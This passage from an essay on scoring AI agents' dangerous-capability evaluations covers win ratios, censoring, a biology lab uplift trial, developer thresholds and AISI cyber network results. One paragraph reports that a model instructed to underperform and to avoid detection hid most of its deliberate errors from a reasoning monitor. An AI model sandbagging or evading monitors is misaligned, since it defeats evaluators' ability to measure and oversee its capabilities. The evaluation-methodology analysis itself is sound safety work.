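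The evaluator still needs complete data up to the horizon. Statisticians can weight complete cases more heavily to make up for missing ones, but Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes note that this works only if the reasons for dropping out are independent of the outcome. An evaluator who stops runs that seem stuck breaks that condition. It is usually simpler to restart the affected runs or continue them from a saved state. The warning sign is a difference between agents in the share of runs that ended with the task incomplete and budget remaining.

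#### Results at several budgets

An evaluator who records progress throughout each 100-million-token run can also report results at 10 and 30 million tokens without further runs. This assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. An agent told it has 100 million tokens may spend the first 10 million exploring, so a few runs with the smaller limit are a useful check.

Reporting several budgets also lets the evaluator pick the most convenient one afterward, so the evaluator should name the main budget beforehand. *Making censored pairs count* recommends choosing a clinically meaningful horizon, regardless of how much follow-up the trial achieved. For a dangerous capability, a meaningful budget is what a plausible attacker would spend. If the ranking of the agents reverses between 10 million and 100 million tokens, the evaluator should report the reversal, because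 which agent is more dangerous would then depend on the attacker's budget.

#### A stated estimand

Without a stated estimand, readers have to infer from a study's methods what its result refers to, and may get it wrong, as *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* points out. For AISI's 32-step network, an evaluator could write:

> We estimate the net benefit of the new agent over the reference agent when both use the same tools on fresh copies of the network. We compare runs first on completion and then on the furthest step reached, within 100 million tokens. If an agent refuses to continue, its run ends at the step it had reached. If a server fault ends a run, we replace that run.

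This covers all five components of an estimand and makes clear that the result doesn't apply to a budget of 10 million tokens or to a version of the agent that never refuses.

### What a win ratio of 1.5 doesn't mean

A win ratio of 1.5 means that an agent wins 60% of the pairs that have a winner, not that it is 50% more capable. For example, an agent that completes 60% of its runs has a win ratio of 1.5 against one that completes 50%, but it completes only 20% more runs.

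Like the net benefit, the win ratio depends on how much results vary. Thomsen and colleagues give the example of a drug for chronic kidney disease. Kidney function falls by an average of 3 units a year without the drug and 2 with it, and individual rates of decline have a standard deviation of 3. With perfect measurements, the win ratio would be 1.46. In a two-year trial, measurement error lowers it to about 1.32 if investigators measure kidney function every three months, and to about 1.27 if they use only the first and last measurements. The drug slows the disease by the same amount in all three cases.

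If a language model grades partial progress inconsistently, the win ratio moves toward 1, and the better agent's lead looks smaller than it is. Evaluators can check for this by grading the same runs twice. If the grades differ a lot, averaging several grades per run should bring the win ratio closer to its true value.

The mix of cases also affects the win ratio. In another of Thomsen and colleagues' examples, a drug raises average kidney function from 50 to 55 in one group of patients and from 60 to 65 in another. The win ratio is 3.17 in each group, but it falls to 2.18 when investigators compare patients across the two groups, because many comparisons then depend on which group a patient came from. Comparing runs only within a task prevents this in a single evaluation. But if one evaluator uses identical copies of a network and another varies its difficulty from run to run, their win ratios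 aren't comparable, even for the same two agents.

Thomsen and colleagues suggest treating the win ratio as a measure of how well two groups can be told apart, much like a non-parametric test. This is sensible for agents too. The evaluator can report the size of the improvement in units that are meaningful on their own, such as completion rates or expert hours, and use the win ratio to show how consistently one agent gets further than the other.

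#### Hand's paradox

People may also read a win ratio as the odds that one agent would do better than the other on the same occasion. *Hand's paradox* shows that this can be badly wrong. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate it with three patients, but the numbers work equally well as the furthest steps that two agents reach on three different networks:

| Network | New agent | Old agent |
|---|---|---|
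| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the evaluator compares every run of the new agent with every run of the old one, the new agent looks worse. It wins 3 of 9 pairs and loses 6, for a win ratio of 0.5. But it looks better if the evaluator compares only runs on the same network, because it then wins 2 pairs and loses 1, for a win ratio of 2.

Doctors can't check for Hand's paradox by experiment, because they can't observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. Evaluators can give both agents identical copies of each network, run each agent several times per network, and report on how many networks each one tends to get further. If the agent that leads on more networks isn't the one favored by the overall win ratio, this indicates Hand's paradox.

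Matching by network doesn't show which agent is better. The new agent completes one more step than the old agent on two networks and five fewer on the third, so it averages 3 steps, compared with 4 for the old agent. Thomsen and colleagues accept that their example is extreme and question whether any overall summary would be relevant in such a case. Matching doesn't prevent circular rankings either. If the first results of A, B and C came from one network, their second results from another and their third results from a third, A would beat B on two networks, B would beat C on two, and C would beat A on two.

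The evaluator also has to decide what two runs must share to count as the same occasion. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical networks can still differ by luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared models on the same questions with both independent and shared random draws. Win rates were generally lower with shared draws, possibly because there were more ties. Two closely related models tied for first with independent draws, but only one of them ranked first with shared draws. Shared draws help find small differences between similar models. Attackers who use different agents won't share random draws, so matching the networks and letting the randomness vary is probably enough for judging a threat.

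## One laboratory trial scored by completion, by progress and by pairs

In 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether language models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. Slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with models than without them, but the group with models was ahead at almost every earlier step.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant lab experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts at five tasks. Three tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless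 virus) formed the core sequence. Each task had a criterion for success and a separate milestone for partial success, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The subjects were people, so the trial doesn't show what an agent could do alone. It measures a model's ability combined with a novice's ability to use it, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. People also differ in skill, which adds variation that repeated runs of one agent don't have. But the scoring problem is the same as for agents, with long tasks, few completions, a lot of partial progress and a reference group for comparison.

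### Few people finished

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
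| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. The P-values come from one-sided tests for a benefit from models, so a value as high as 0.759 means that results were slightly worse with models.

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and their median predictions were also too high, at 27% and 12%. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the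 odds, so it can't distinguish between models that help a fair amount and models that don't help.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan later, but before they learned who was in which group. In that plan, they replaced the original test with one better suited to rare outcomes. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level before unblinding. The core sequence, the single tasks and the milestones were planned outcomes. The two analyses most favorable to models, a pooled estimate and a step-by-step comparison, are weaker evidence because the first was post hoc and the paper describes the second as exploratory.

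### Progress through the steps

A hierarchical analysis combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). The observed ratio for the core sequence was only 0.79, but the estimate is above 1 because the analysis also uses results from tasks where the group with models did better. That is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but cloning might be a real exception.

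For the step-by-step comparison, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. For each task, they fitted a proportional odds model, which assumes the same odds ratio at every step. The probability that AI models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

The group with models had higher counts at 21 of the 22 steps, all except final success at cloning. The steps depend on each other, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate experiments would be. If more people in one group start a task and both groups then drop out at the same rate, the first group will be ahead at every later step too. Seven of the steps require only that a participant reported starting a task or requested materials, even if the materials were wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in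 molecular biology?* counts 17 steps instead of 22, and the group with models was ahead at 16 of them.

### The cloning task in pairs

Cloning is the best task for comparing the measures because success and progress give conflicting results there. Its milestone can also serve as a lower level on the same scale as success, because anyone who met the criterion for success had necessarily met the one for the milestone. That isn't true of virus production, where 14 people with models succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone.

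The following calculation is not in the paper. It uses counts implied by the published percentages:

| Furthest level in molecular cloning | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 12 | 14 |
| Milestone only | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 55 | 58 |

The odds ratio is 0.82 for success (95% interval 0.35 to 1.9) and 1.29 for reaching at least the milestone (0.62 to 2.7). Comparing each of the 77 people with models with each of the 76 without gives 5,852 pairs:

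| Tier | Wins with models | Losses | Contribution to net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 744 | 910 | −2.8 |
| Milestone | 580 | 220 | +6.2 |
| Both tiers | 1,324 | 1,130 | +3.3 |

The other 3,398 pairs are ties. The win ratio is 1.17, so the pairwise comparison favors models, while the success rate favors the internet alone. Success is compared first, but the models' lead comes from the milestone. The 95% interval for the net benefit is about −11 to +17 points, so the lead is as uncertain as the difference in success rates.

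The same calculation gives win ratios of 1.70 for cell culture and 2.08 for RNA quantification, whose milestones are also nested. These ratios agree in direction with the success rates, though both intervals for the net benefit include zero. The disagreement therefore occurs only in cloning, where six more people stopped at the milestone with models than without.

The disagreement depends on how much the milestone is worth relative to success. If success is worth 1 and the milestone is worth *v*, the average scores are (12 + 10*v*)/77 with models and (14 + 4*v*)/76 without, so the group with models scores higher if *v* is above about 0.37. This weight can also be a probability. Suppose the trial had continued, the same share of people in both groups had gone from the milestone to success, and nobody below the milestone had succeeded. The group with models would have had the higher success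 rate if that share was more than about 37%. Ranking people by success first and then counting pairs doesn't show that the result depends on this number.

### Two readings of early progress

Models may have helped, and the trial may have been too short and too small for completions to show it. The cell culture results support this. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), and among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, and that pass/fail scoring misses this.

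In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because people need time to learn to use the models and to build tools around them. But he thinks the trial is evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

Alternatively, early progress may be a poor predictor of finishing. Of the participants who reached the cloning milestone, 12 of 22 with models succeeded (55%), compared with 14 of 18 without models (78%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair, because models may help weaker participants reach the milestone, and those participants would probably find the rest harder. But models could also raise progress without raising completion in this way.

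A recount of one early step further supports this reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, checked what people had actually used for cloning. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 were using a wrong combination by their last attempt and another four were using the wrong method. Only 29 could still have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. In the original data, 56 of the 60 had requested the correct materials, which, with only 12 successes, suggests that they knew what to do and lacked the practical skill. But many had requested several options, only some of which were correct.

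Many people therefore received credit on the scale for a correct decision they hadn't made. The error affects the 22-step comparison and the proportional odds model for cloning, but not the pairwise calculation, because assessors judged the milestone on a finished product. Measuring the error's effect on the comparison between groups would require the same recount for people without models.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They don't conclude that models are unhelpful. If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models could turn early progress into completions fairly quickly.

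Success rates on single tasks don't reliably predict how many people finish either. According to Active Site, the probability of completing the core sequence is the product of the probabilities for the three tasks. Multiplying the overall success rates gives 2.0% with models and 1.2% without, but 5.2% of people with models and 6.6% of people without them finished. The products are too low because the tasks weren't independent. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and somebody who is good at one task is probably good at others. The products also put the group with models ahead, although a larger share of the group without them finished.

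Finishing the whole sequence may not be the right test. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the lab is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest path to it requires only foundational skills. If they are right, the better results in cell culture matter even if they don't lead to more completions of this sequence.

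The second reading seems right that the earliest steps, such as requesting materials, should carry little weight. It is less convincing about the milestones, which require a measured result. The trial doesn't rule out either reading for those.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study shows how much the number of attempts can matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gave a three-day task to ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no lab experience. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

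| Outcome | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper lists each person's results, so all 25 pairs can be compared by the furthest day passed. On the first attempt, the ChatGPT group wins 14 pairs, loses 2 and ties 9, for a win ratio of 7. Counting each person's best attempt lowers the ratio to 2.7 (8 wins, 3 losses and 14 ties). The second attempts aren't a clean test of ChatGPT, though, because experts helped people who were stuck.

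Even a win ratio of 7 is weak evidence with ten people. In a permutation test, 37% of the ways to divide them into two groups of five produce a difference at least as large. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with AI improving people's skills but say the study was too small to establish this. They argue that studies like theirs shouldn't aim for statistical significance and should instead record where people go wrong and how they use the AI. Those records would help explain a result, but they can't replace a comparison large enough to show whether more people finish with AI.

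### What data would decide

Repeating Active Site's trial at the same size might not resolve the dispute. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who had learned the results, and their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. At 7%, there would again be only about five completions in that group. These forecasts may be too low, since models' benchmark results have often improved faster than forecasters expected.

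Making the trial larger is expensive. If models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, an increase by the pooled ratio of 1.42, a conventional two-sided test would need about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Righetti says the original trial, with about 76 people per group, cost $1.9 million, but that most of the costs are fixed.

Money would be better spent on a longer trial than on more participants. If participants could continue for another two months, researchers could see what share of those who had stopped at a milestone went on to finish, and whether it was similar in both groups. In cloning, that would replace the unknown *v* with an observed rate. The milestone would deserve little credit if hardly anyone finished, but if most did, the low completion rate at eight weeks would mainly reflect the deadline.

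Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would show whether models help with the last part of a task, which only a few people reached in Active Site's trial. Researchers could give everyone the same correct starting point for each segment, so that the comparison didn't depend on who had got that far unaided. They would still need some full attempts, because starting each segment from a correct point is easier than continuing from one's own mistakes.

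These results would not establish that progress predicts completion in general, because completion and a nested milestone are bound to be correlated within a trial. For better evidence, researchers need several trials with different models, so they can check whether the models that most improve progress also most improve completion.

Agent evaluators can collect this evidence much more easily. They can run successive generations of agents on the same tasks with the same budget and check whether milestone scores improve before completion rates do. On AISI's 32-step network, average progress did rise before any model finished, but this is only one network, and evaluators would also need to include tasks on which early progress never led to a completion.

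## What each measure would change in a threshold decision

Developers' threshold definitions determine whether early progress on a task such as AISI's 32-step network should lead to new safeguards. These definitions mostly use words such as "significantly", "many" and "hardened" instead of completion rates.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan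 and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Both conditions are absolute, since neither compares the model with a reference agent. They also don't specify how often the model has to succeed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains absolute and relative thresholds. One covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. A model can meet it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly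 explains much of the doubling.

Anthropic also admits that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy instead calls for a strong argument from developers that the risk is low. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, the current policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. This flexibility is understandable when tests become outdated within months, but it prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether it chose the deciding measure before it saw the results.

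Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capabilities at which models could cause severe harm without further mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" followed by a broader assessment, and says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that addition but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

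Measuring partial progress suits an early-warning evaluation, which is meant to raise an alarm before a model can complete the harmful task. Deciding that a model has reached a critical level calls for a measure closer to full completion.

### Completion, partial credit and expert judgment in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both kinds of score to measure an agent's skill at turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitBench* gives partial credit for up to 16 abilities that the agent demonstrates on the way to running its own code on the target, while *ExploitGym* gives credit only if the agent gets that code to run.

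Partial credit on *ExploitBench* can give very different agents similar scores. An agent that demonstrates 4 of the 16 abilities on each of the 41 flaws scores 25%. One that fully exploits ten flaws and demonstrates no abilities on the other 31 scores 24%, but only the second agent has working attacks.

The *ExploitBench* score also combines five attempts at each flaw, and one full success in five earns full credit. An agent that succeeds in 60% of independent attempts would therefore score about 99%. This reasonably measures what an attacker with several tries could do, but it isn't a completion rate for single runs. Irregular reported both kinds of figure when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, and its average success rate was 59%.

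GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from tests in which experts gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

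Two successes don't show that a model can attack "many" hardened systems. Irregular's results were also more mixed than a Critical rating might suggest. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But none of its attacks worked on a fully hardened target, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. OpenAI still had to judge how far its own successes would generalize. Its decision seems right, because a few confirmed attacks on widely used products are stronger evidence of danger than failures elsewhere are of safety.

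#### Refusals in the biology tests

In biology, OpenAI compares scores with "indicative thresholds", mostly set at the 80th percentile of expert performance. These tests consist of questions rather than long tasks, but they show how much the treatment of refusals can matter:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
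| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above three of the four thresholds and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra would have been above only two.

The percentages for tacit knowledge correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, gives 38 of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as successes makes sense when an evaluator wants to rule a capability out, because if a model scores below the threshold even then, its actual ability is probably below it too. This method is poor for showing that a model has a capability, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

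OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the evaluations used for each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". Clinical trials similarly separate primary from secondary endpoints. Fixing the first list before testing would make it harder for OpenAI to choose the deciding evaluation afterward.

Anthropic's recent conclusions often compare one of its models with another. It judged that Claude Opus 5 doesn't exceed the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, it placed Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5. Anthropic later reported that, on its cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5. These comparisons can help a company choose safeguards, but readers also need to know what the reference model can do.

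### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evaluations had led the company to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore tightened its safeguards before it had determined whether Astra met the threshold.

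Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with Opus 4.5 is easier than judging whether it crosses an absolute threshold, and a false alarm only results in an extra report.

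One confirmed success can be enough to rule a capability in, but no number of failures can prove that it is absent. If an agent's true completion rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest completion rate not ruled out |
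|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the agent's true success rate were at the upper bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the evaluator would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in a laboratory therefore can't rule out that the agent would very probably succeed at least once for an attacker who tried ten times.

The formula also holds only if the runs reflect the agent's full capability. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, longer runs or further training might achieve more. Models may also be able to fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers,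 compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But because the ability exists, a series of failed runs is less reassuring than it looks in the table.

A failure can also come before the part of the task that matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network focused on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved at another point in its development) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had ruled out the capability for "Claude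 Mythos Preview" would have needed to rule it out again for each new checkpoint.

### The 32-step network under each measure

AISI's results on the 32-step network, with up to 100 million tokens per run, make it possible to compare the measures on real data. The last two columns give one-sided 95% bounds on the completion rate, which apply only to this network and this test setup:

| Model | Average steps | Completions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
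|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% |

Suppose a rule called for stronger safeguards at a completion rate of 20% (OpenAI's definition of Critical contains no such number). The later Mythos checkpoint would be above the threshold, because its lower bound is 30%. Opus 4.6 never finished, but its results would not rule out a rate of 20%. Only four more failed runs would have been enough to do so. Results for the first Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 would be inconclusive, so an evaluator would have to make more runs or treat both models as above the threshold.

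#### Completion alone

Before April 2026, completion alone gave no signal on this network, because no model had finished it. Then Mythos Preview finished three times.

Those three completions prove that the model can do the task, but they are much weaker evidence that it improves on Opus 4.6. Although Mythos Preview wins 30 of the 100 pairs and loses none, Fisher's exact test gives a P-value of 0.21, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 21% of the time. An evaluator who waited for a significant difference between the two models would have delayed a decision that the first completion already justified.

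The comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints has the same problem. The earlier one completed as many runs as GPT-5.5, so the later one again wins 42 of 100 pairs and loses 12, for a win ratio of 3.5 and a P-value of about 0.37. This doesn't show that the later checkpoint is better, but it doesn't show that the two are similar either, because the upper bound on the increase in completion rate is about 67 percentage points. The later checkpoint's completions on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

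#### Progress through the steps

Average progress gave an earlier warning than completions did. Opus 4.6, released in February, completed half the steps on average, far more than older models. AISI reported the first completions about two months later. A government could have used those two months to warn companies or prepare tests of harder networks.

But the average doesn't show that most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it completed. If a completed run counts as 32 steps, those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten runs. The other seven averaged about 18, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. The completed runs therefore contributed about four-fifths of the increase from 16 to 22.

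An ordinal shift analysis would show this pattern, but it can also lead to a false alarm when agents improve only on harmless early steps. Suppose every run of an old agent stops at step 4 and every run of a new one stops at step 8. With ten runs each, the new agent wins all 100 pairwise comparisons, which is very strong evidence of progress. But if the first eight steps only involve exploring the network, no attacker is any closer to causing damage. The Active Site trial had a similar weakness, since some of its early steps required only a request for materials.

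Evaluators can reduce this risk by merging the harmless early steps into one level and deciding in advance which milestone should cause concern. Security experts might choose the point where a human attacker could take over and finish the job. If a larger share of runs reached that point, that would be a reason to test more, even if no run completed the task.

#### Pairs with steps as a second tier

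Adding the furthest step as a tier below completion would use more of the data, but it requires the result of every run. Averages and completion counts aren't enough, as two invented sets of runs show. Both match AISI's published averages for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint (to the nearest step) and their completion counts:

| | Opus 4.6 runs | Mythos Preview runs | Pairs won and lost by Mythos Preview |
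|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | Ten stop at step 16 | Three finish, five stop at 18, two at 17 | 100 won, 0 lost |
| Second possibility | Eight stop at step 19, two at 4 | Three finish, six stop at 18, one at 16 | 44 won, 56 lost |

Mythos Preview wins every pair in the first case and has a win ratio of 0.79 in the second. AISI also plots the range between each model's best and worst runs, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't determine the result.

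### Zero Energy

By December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed a harder network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no route the designers had planted for the agent to find. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included as a control, never succeeded.

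Completion rates are enough to answer the absolute question. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a lower bound of 78%, and 11 in 11 give 76%. A partial score would add almost nothing, because both models always reached the end.

The pairwise measures are much less informative here. GPT-6.2 Astra ties with GPT-6 Astra in all 132 pairs, so its net benefit is zero and its win ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero). If the evaluator counted GPT-6 Astra's run that was interrupted by a server fault as a failure, GPT-6.2 Astra would win 12 of 144 pairs and lose none, making its win ratio infinite. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra's completion rate would fall only from 76% to 66%, which would not change the practical conclusion.

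These completion rates still don't transfer directly to attacks on real companies. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If the same error affected GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between the two would be fair, but the 12 successes would overstate what GPT-6.2 Astra can do on a correctly configured network.

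Even so, the result was enough for some decisions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice depends on what attackers may soon be able to do, so waiting for a significant difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra would make little sense.

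### Weak and dangerous references

A relative measure can't settle an absolute threshold, because its value depends on the reference as much as on the new agent. AISI's networks provide an example of each mistake:

- **A weak reference:** Opus 4.6 got so much further than GPT-4o on the 32-step network that it probably won nearly every pair. Its win ratio would have been enormous, yet it had never completed the network.
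- **A dangerous reference:** GPT-6.2 Astra has a net benefit of zero against GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Somebody who saw only that number might conclude that there was nothing new to worry about, when both models break into the network almost every time.

In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models designed DNA sequences to bind certain proteins, and OpenAI compared their designs with those of Ledidi, a freely available design program. Because Ledidi is a relatively simple baseline, OpenAI set the indicative threshold high, at a 90% win rate, which is a win ratio of 9 if there are no ties. GPT-6 Astra won 11.3% of the comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7%.

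Requiring a high win rate helps, but it doesn't fix a poor outcome measure. Another model scored the designs, and OpenAI is retiring the test partly because nobody had confirmed that better scores meant better binding in a laboratory. A 90% win rate would have shown that Astra was better than Ledidi at producing designs that the model scored highly, but not whether Astra was dangerous.

#### Keeping the reference fixed

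If evaluators compare each new agent with the one before it, many small gains can add up unnoticed. Suppose a company accepts any new agent whose completion rate is no more than 10 percentage points above its predecessor's. If the original agent completes 10% of tasks, its successors could complete 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five would pass. If the company compared every successor with the original agent instead, the second would fail.

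Anthropic's use of the AI models of 2023 has this advantage, but "the best AI models as of 2023" doesn't specify which tools the models had or how much money people could spend on them. A reference agent for a long task has to include the model, its tools, its instructions and its budget, because changing any of them can change how far the agent gets. The evaluator should also keep the agent working and occasionally repeat some of its runs. If an unchanged reference agent suddenly performs better, the task or the grader has probably changed.

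A fixed reference eventually becomes too weak to distinguish between new agents, because they all beat it in every pair. The evaluator can then add a stronger second reference, run both references on the same tasks, and continue to report results against the first.

The reference model also needs its own absolute assessment. A finding that a new model is "no more capable than Claude Mythos 5" is useful if people know what Mythos 5 can do and believe its safeguards are adequate. Otherwise, the uncertainty about Mythos 5 also applies to the new model.

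### Non-inferiority margins

A company that wants to reuse an old model's safeguards needs evidence that the new model isn't much more capable. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't provide that evidence. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview did not differ significantly on the 32-step network, but the later one may have been far more capable.

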